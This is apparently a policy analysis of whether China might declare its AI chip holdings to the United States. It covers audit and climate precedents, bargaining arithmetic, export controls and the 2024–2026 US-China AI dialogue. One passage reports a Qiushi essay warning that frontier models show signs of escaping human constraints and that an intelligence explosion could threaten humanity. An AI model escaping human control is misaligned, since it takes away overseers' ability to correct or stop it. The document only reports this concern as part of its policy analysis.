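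The arrangement has nevertheless survived four years of poor relations. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became its first head to visit mainland China. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met two senior Chinese officials in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). In 2022 the inspectors had worked only in Hong Kong, so China has since allowed them to work on the mainland.

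The Congressional Research Service judged that the 2020 law had probably led China to agree. The timing fits, but China had already offered joint inspections, which would presumably have left its officials with more control. The threat seems to have changed the terms China would accept. Because Congress had written the threat into law, Chinese negotiators could not hope to talk an American president out of it.

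### Climate reports without penalties

In climate talks, China accepted more outside scrutiny without facing a comparable penalty, but took longer to do so. At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the United States wanted other countries to be able to check large developing economies' reports on their efforts to limit emissions. China, already the world's largest emitter, objected that outside checks on policies it paid for itself would violate its sovereignty.

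Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then offered American help in raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, on condition that all major economies were transparent. China did not need the money, but many poorer countries did, and they might have blamed China if they had lost it.

Under the compromise in the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would do their own checks on the policies they paid for and report the results every two years. Other countries could carry out "international consultations and analysis", as long as they respected national sovereignty. A year later, governments meeting in Cancún agreed that experts would analyze the reports and other countries could ask questions, but that nobody would discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate. China submitted its first such report in early 2017, about two years after the target date.

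By then China had accepted a common system. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to report its emissions and progress, but it rules out punishment and allows flexibility for developing countries that need it "in the light of their capacities". Under the detailed rules governments adopted in 2018, a developing country can report three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It has to say which flexibility it is using and why, but expert reviewers cannot challenge its claim to need it.

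China gained some status from the climate negotiations. In November 2014, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing, which presented China as a partner whose consent mattered. The reporting rules also let China keep its place among the developing countries while using the same system as the United States.

### Why chips would be harder

In the audit dispute, Washington could offer not to delist Chinese companies, because it had only threatened to do so. It already restricts China's access to chips, so a similar offer would mean giving up a policy that many American officials value. It could instead threaten new sanctions, such as those Bessent has suggested might be imposed on Chinese AI companies. But the threat of delisting worked partly because Chinese companies still had a great deal to lose in New York. China already buys few American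 chips legally, so threatening to cut off those sales would have much less effect.

The audit board and the officials who enforce export controls also want information for different reasons. The board wants accurate accounts, and honest Chinese companies benefit when investors trust theirs. The officials want to stop Chinese companies from getting chips. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary on a state-run news site, reported that a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission could not get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies in July 2026. The commission advises Congress and had urged tighter technology controls. Three months later, senior Chinese regulators received the head of the audit board.

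Climate reports are even less dangerous to China, because a rival cannot use an emissions inventory to cut off its coal. The flexibility in the Paris system would also be harder to copy for chips. It might mean letting China report later than the United States or in wider ranges, which would not work with a strict limit on compute.

### What happens if the concession is withdrawn

Even a trade on good terms can fail, because the United States can withdraw most concessions after China has made a disclosure it cannot take back. In the earlier example, China loses 4 units immediately and gains 10 only if the concession lasts. If *p* is the chance that the concession lasts, and China gains nothing if it is withdrawn, China's expected gain is 10*p* − 4 units. China should accept only if *p* is above 40%. It expects to gain 1 unit if it thinks the chance is 50%, and to lose 1 if it thinks the chance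 is 30%.

Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that a US concession on chips would outlast the president who granted it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and by mid-July it had lifted the order for one of them. MacCarthy and Schonander also report that members of Congress want tough new limits on chip sales and on the use of American technology in other countries' data centers. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and left again as presidents changed.

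Small steps can make the trade worthwhile for China even when trust is low. Suppose China divides its declaration into four parts and loses 1 unit by disclosing each. The United States promises to deliver a quarter of the concession, worth 2.5 units to China, after each part. Suppose also the United States will either deliver every time or never deliver. If it delivers, China gains 6 units overall. If it doesn't, China stops after the first part and loses 1 unit instead of 4. If *q* is the chance that the United States delivers, China's expected gain is 6*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above one in seven.

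| Number of equal steps | China's loss if the United States never delivers | Chance of reliability China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6% |

Small steps would probably help less than this. An unreliable government might keep its side of the deal three times and then withdraw whatever it could. If the concession were permission to rent chips abroad, China would have disclosed everything and kept only the benefit it had already received. If the concession were delivered chips, China would keep three-quarters of them, worth 7.5 units, and would still be 3.5 units ahead. China should therefore prefer delivered chips to permissions, as long as it believes nobody can switch them off remotely.

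A declaration may also be hard to divide into equal parts. A list of suppliers, for example, does most of its damage as soon as the other side reads it. If the first of the four parts did 3 units of damage to China, China would need a 33% chance that the United States was reliable, rather than the 14% it would need with equal parts. If China started with an approximate total that did only 0.5 units of damage, it would need about 8%.

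The United States would then have a similar problem. China could declare a total that American analysts had already estimated, collect the first concession, and stop before declaring anything more useful. Washington should therefore keep its early concessions small too, even though that would make the first steps less attractive to China.

The audit agreement handles this problem by repeating the exchange. Inspectors return repeatedly, and if China obstructs them, the board can reinstate its old finding at any time and revive the threat of delisting. A compute agreement could pair a yearly declaration with a yearly quota of chips. If either side stopped, the other could stop too, although the United States would still know what China had already declared.

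### Should export controls be part of the bargain?

Many of the things China might want involve American export controls, which several American writers think should stay out of AI talks. In a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that technical experts from both governments should use the talks to compare how they test AI models and reduce specific risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. They do not want the talks to be a negotiation, so each side would adopt safety measures because it thought them sensible, not in exchange for the other's actions.

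Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The writers explicitly reject giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They also think the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, so their rule would restrain both sides.

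Other Americans want to keep export controls out of any deal because they value the controls highly. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to keep the largest possible lead over China, and he thinks the two countries can still cooperate on safety. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Some critics also expect Beijing to use AI talks as a cover for complaints about export controls, according to ChinaFile. If Washington made concessions in exchange for openness, China might start withholding information it now publishes without getting anything in return, such as what appears to be its national total of AI compute.

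The main argument for negotiating over export controls is that they would affect a compute declaration even if nobody mentioned them, because they are the reason a list of chip types or suppliers could hurt China. If negotiators leave them off the agenda, American officials stay free to use the declaration to enforce them, and China has little reason to sign. The suspension of the blacklist rule in 2025 also makes it hard to argue that export controls are never negotiable. Salib and Goldstein already combine economic pressure with AI policy, since they want the United States to be ready to threaten China's trade to get an AI deal.

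Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia through 2028, so American leverage may well grow in the meantime. The argument that Washington should bargain soon, before China's own chips make the controls worthless, is therefore weak for now.

Whether talks should exclude export controls depends on their purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander propose expert exchanges, which don't require chip counts, so excluding the controls would do little harm. McGuire's position is harder to defend, because he also wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American AI. China would have to accept limits, and probably verification, while the American government was tightening China's chip supply. China might agree if it feared AI accidents enough, but the United States would be offering it little in return.

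A narrower bargain would leave the controls on new sales in place. The United States could offer amnesty for chips that owners register and forbid its officials to use the declarations in export-control cases. It would give up some prosecutions but would not send China any new chips. It would be hard to verify that officials obeyed the ban. The amnesty would be easier to trust if Congress wrote it into law, as it did with the delisting threat, because a later president could not cancel it alone.

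## Reading Beijing's words and conduct on AI

China does not seem to have taken an official public position for or against compute declarations. Its leaders often talk about AI safety and have held several rounds of talks with the United States, so a drafter has to judge what these statements and talks imply about declaring chips.

### How much a statement should change one's mind

A friendly statement from China is useful evidence that it is willing to disclose data only if an unwilling China would be less likely to make it. Suppose an American negotiator thinks there is a 20% chance that China would trade chip data for concessions, and a Chinese leader then calls for AI to stay under human control. If the negotiator thinks a willing government would say this 90% of the time and an unwilling one 85% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 21%.

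Suppose that China sends engineers to discuss how to count chips. If a willing government would do this 30% of the time and an unwilling one 5%, the estimated chance that China is willing should rise to 60%. If China sends no engineers, the estimate should fall only to about 16%, because even a willing government usually would not have sent them yet. So China's silence about compute declarations is weak evidence that it would refuse them.

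### Geneva, May 2024

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to hold AI talks, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which relies on four attendees, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". China expressed much the same suspicion about a proposed ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

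The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the Chinese approach to past climate talks, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the whole relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security and risk management. If this is right, China's attendance was better evidence that it wanted calmer relations than that it wanted rules for AI.

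China's supporting agencies included its economic planning commission, which helps decide where data centers go, and its industry ministry, which oversees chipmaking. These agencies would probably have to supply the figures for any declaration of computing power. There are no reports that the Americans asked them for such figures.

Despite the poor start in Geneva, Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons six months later. That promise required no reports or inspections, so it was much easier to make than a promise to declare chips would be.

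### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official talks on AI risks then stopped for about two years. Sullivan told the incoming Trump team to continue them, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. A Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that Chinese models would soon have similar hacking abilities, and that people could misuse a powerful model wherever its developer was based.

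Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Afterward, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The Chinese announcement did not specify its topics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Governments can cooperate toward that goal without telling each other how many chips they have.

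Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On September 20 he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides.

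The choice of leaders matters for compute because Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs and trade restrictions. They are well placed to exchange openness for economic concessions, but their dual role makes it easy for China to turn a conversation about AI safety into one about export controls, as it did in Geneva.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November", while China's State Council said "in November". The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and Berkowitz reported that it had announced both sides would use that term, but the Chinese version said "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a good reason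 to check the Chinese text before relying on an American account of what China has accepted.

The incident channel could become a modest test of openness. To use it, a government would have to admit that something had gone wrong, and perhaps name the company or data center involved. Each report would reveal one event, much as China's advance notice of a missile launch reveals that launch but not the size of the arsenal. The test depends on details that the two governments have not published. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments also need to talk regularly before an emergency.

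### Did the November dialogue take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue also held a session that month. In September, China had said it was willing to continue the exchanges. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, neither the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting nor reports of Bessent's main interview mentioned a session of the dialogue. One may have been held quietly, or the governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as one.

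The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

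Neither account suggests that anyone discussed declaring chips. Bessent did talk about chips in his interview, but as goods the United States would sell or withhold. He said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, that China had ordered few, and that Washington had "curtailed" remote access to better ones. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

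The timing of Washington's rule on overseas data centers gave China grounds for complaint. Washington announced the rule on the Monday of that week, and it took effect on the day the presidents met. On November 6, before the announcement, He Lifeng protested to Bessent about recent American trade restrictions, Xinhua reported. On November 12 the state-run China Daily, in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports.

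Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published agenda or a list of delegates for the AI dialogue would be more informative than another statement about human control.

### Equal rights and control in China's official texts

Both supporters and opponents of a declaration could cite principles in China's official texts on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. This could help a negotiator who wanted China to accept verification. But the initiative's call applies to AI systems, and a government can make a model traceable to its own regulators without telling a rival what chips it owns.

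The initiative also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or strength. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China could use the principle of equal rights to demand that American companies report on the same terms as Chinese ones. It could also argue that the principle requires the United States to sell it chips first.

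In July 2025 China published an action plan that treats computing power mainly as infrastructure for countries to build and share. The plan includes common standards for computing power, which could eventually help countries agree on the units to use in declarations. But these standards are for connecting data centers and would not commit countries to report what the centers contain. That month China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. It could in principle receive declarations, though Washington would be unlikely to consider an organization based there neutral.

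The AI passages of the November 2025 arms-control white paper mostly concern military uses. The government asks major powers to be prudent and wants weapons to stay under human control. The paper's passage on nuclear transparency may be a better guide to China's likely position on declaring compute. If China applied the same conditions to chips, it would decide for itself what to disclose and want trust to come first. It could still publish a national total, as it already seems to do, but it would probably resist a fixed form requiring the same details from every country.

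In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

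An essay in the party's journal is better evidence of official thinking than a scholar's article, though it is not a negotiating offer. Fear of AI could make China more willing to accept a verified agreement, because it would see more benefit in preventing a disaster. But a frightened government might also want more chips so that it did not have to depend on American restraint. The essay therefore suggests that a deal is somewhat more likely, but it does not show that China would disclose chip data to get one.

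### The dispute over tracking in Nvidia's chips

China's clearest action on chip monitoring was hostile. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking functions, and that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

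The regulator published no technical evidence for the allegation, but the concern about tracking had some basis. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it was not a backdoor, but it showed that locating a chip by country was practical.

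Fear of surveillance is only one possible reason for the summons. Washington had said about two weeks earlier that it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and China may have wanted to discourage those purchases to send more business to Huawei. It may also have wanted leverage to get better chips. Any one of these motives would have been enough to prompt the summons, so the dispute does not prove that China would reject every kind of chip monitoring.

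China's preference for shared satellites over American ones in the test-ban talks suggests that it would reject monitoring that only the United States controlled. A chip location check might be more acceptable if both countries could inspect the design, both had to install it, and a neutral body received the results. Chinese officials would still worry, because even a perfectly neutral check would expose smuggled chips.

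### China's record on military-AI declarations

China has signed some international statements on AI and refused others. In February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague. It has not joined the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched the same year. It also declined to endorse the document from the second conference, held in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

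These refusals are weak evidence of whether China would accept inspections, because the documents were not binding and did not require anyone to count weapons or chips. They do show that China sometimes rejects even undemanding commitments, though it has accepted others that Washington refused, such as the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

If Bessent's account is right, China accepted a promise on military AI in Shenzhen that resembles parts of the documents it had avoided. Perhaps it was more comfortable agreeing directly with the United States, as an equal, than joining a text that others had organized. One agreement known mainly from an American official is weak evidence for this, but it fits how China settled the test-ban voting rule in 1996, when its ambassador insisted on dealing directly with Washington. China might therefore be more likely to join a compute declaration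 if the two governments drafted it together before inviting others.

### Scholars who support verification

Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The group's first statement, in October 2023, recommended that governments monitor large data centers. In Beijing in March 2024, the group called for countries to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability.

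In Venice that September, participants called for research into ways for states to check safety claims made by developers, and potentially by other states. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for "verifiable" red lines, meaning that outsiders could confirm whether AI developers had respected them.

These statements show that some eminent Chinese scientists regard verification as a legitimate goal and can say so publicly, including at meetings in China. But the participants signed as individuals and did not commit the Chinese government to anything. The Beijing statement also called only for domestic registration, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its own borders. A Chinese official could support this and still refuse to share the register with the United States.

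Around the May summit, the newsletter aisafetychina collected the views of Chinese foreign-policy experts, which it stressed did not represent official policy. These experts were more cautious. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She preferred narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the promise about nuclear weapons by adding more detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk, and red lines that both countries could accept.

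Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to addressing declarations. She supported exchanging information about safety incidents and testing methods, but only if both sides did so. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" that the United States defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security threats. A declaration that required Chinese cloud companies to list their chips and customers would raise both objections, unless American companies had to do the same and China had helped write the form.

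The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that outside experts widely link to China's Ministry of State Security, made a more ambitious but general argument that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective AI governance. The institute's official ties make its essay somewhat better evidence of Beijing's views than a professor's article, but the government can still ignore ideas from a think tank close to it.

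The proposals from Xiao and Cai overlap a good deal with Bessent's agenda of model testing and incident reports, which makes progress on those subjects likely. But neither requires a government to disclose how much compute it has, so the dialogue could achieve its aims for years without making a compute declaration any more likely.

### Safety talks or another way to fight export controls?

Optimists can point out that China now takes AI risks more seriously and has assigned the talks to a vice premier. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* quotes Sullivan as saying that China's "level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". Chinese experts and American officials now propose some of the same first steps, and the Qiushi essay suggests that concern about losing control of AI has reached the party's main theoretical outlet. On this reading, the dialogue could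 start with model testing and move on to harder subjects once both sides had some practice.

Skeptics expect a repeat of Geneva. The same article describes what Washington sees as a familiar pattern, in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for special treatment, and gets concessions that Americans later regret. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, also doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. He thinks China is behind because it could not keep up. If he is right, China has a strong reason to use any talks to seek more chips or to slow down the American companies ahead of it.

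The skeptics are probably right that China uses AI talks to contest export controls. It did so in Geneva, and it protested along the same lines in November 2026. But this does not show that it would refuse a declaration. Export controls are the main reason a list of its chips would be dangerous for China, so even a government willing to make a deal would complain about them.

China would be bargaining rather than complaining if it offered to report its chips in return for something from Washington, such as licenses to rent data centers abroad. In its public statements, it asks for relief from the controls and promises nothing about chips in return. This favors the skeptics somewhat, though governments often make such offers in private first.

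The United States does not seem to have asked for a declaration either. Bessent's agenda has covered rogue AI agents, criminals, model testing and incident alerts. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Without a specific request, China has had nothing to accept, refuse or bargain over.

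Even a public refusal would not be conclusive, since China reversed its position on national technical means during the test-ban talks. A negotiator risks very little by rejecting a first draft, and may do so to seek better terms.

### Signals, from cheap words to costly acts

The signals below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence that China would declare its compute. China has clearly given only the first two.

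1. **Leaders call for safe AI under human control.** Xi did so again in Shenzhen. A government that never intended to disclose anything could say the same.
2. **China attends talks and agrees to more.** This takes some effort and can show that Beijing wants better relations, but a delegation can attend for years without revealing a number.
3. **Officials endorse verification between states.** Chinese scientists have done this. The same words from the foreign ministry would mean more, particularly if they covered chips or data centers and not only weapons.
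4. **China reports an embarrassing incident.** Using the new channel to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI system would show that Beijing can share bad news with a rival. It would still reveal little about its total compute.
5. **Officials name a price.** An offer to exchange chip figures for a particular concession would show that China was bargaining, even if the first price was far too high.
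6. **Engineers negotiate the form.** If the industry ministry sent people to argue about units, thresholds and who counts as a chip's owner, China would be spending scarce expertise on a declaration that it might actually sign.
7. **China confirms a total that outsiders can interpret.** It would have to explain which chips the total included and how it converted them into a common unit. American analysts could then start subtracting the chips they already knew about.
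8. **Inspectors visit a large civilian data center.** China would probably choose a site with only legal chips for the first visit. The signal would be much stronger if the inspectors could choose the site from a sealed list.
9. **China discloses chip types, owners and suppliers while export controls remain.** Washington could use this information against Chinese companies immediately, so a government that was only pretending to cooperate would be very unlikely to provide it.
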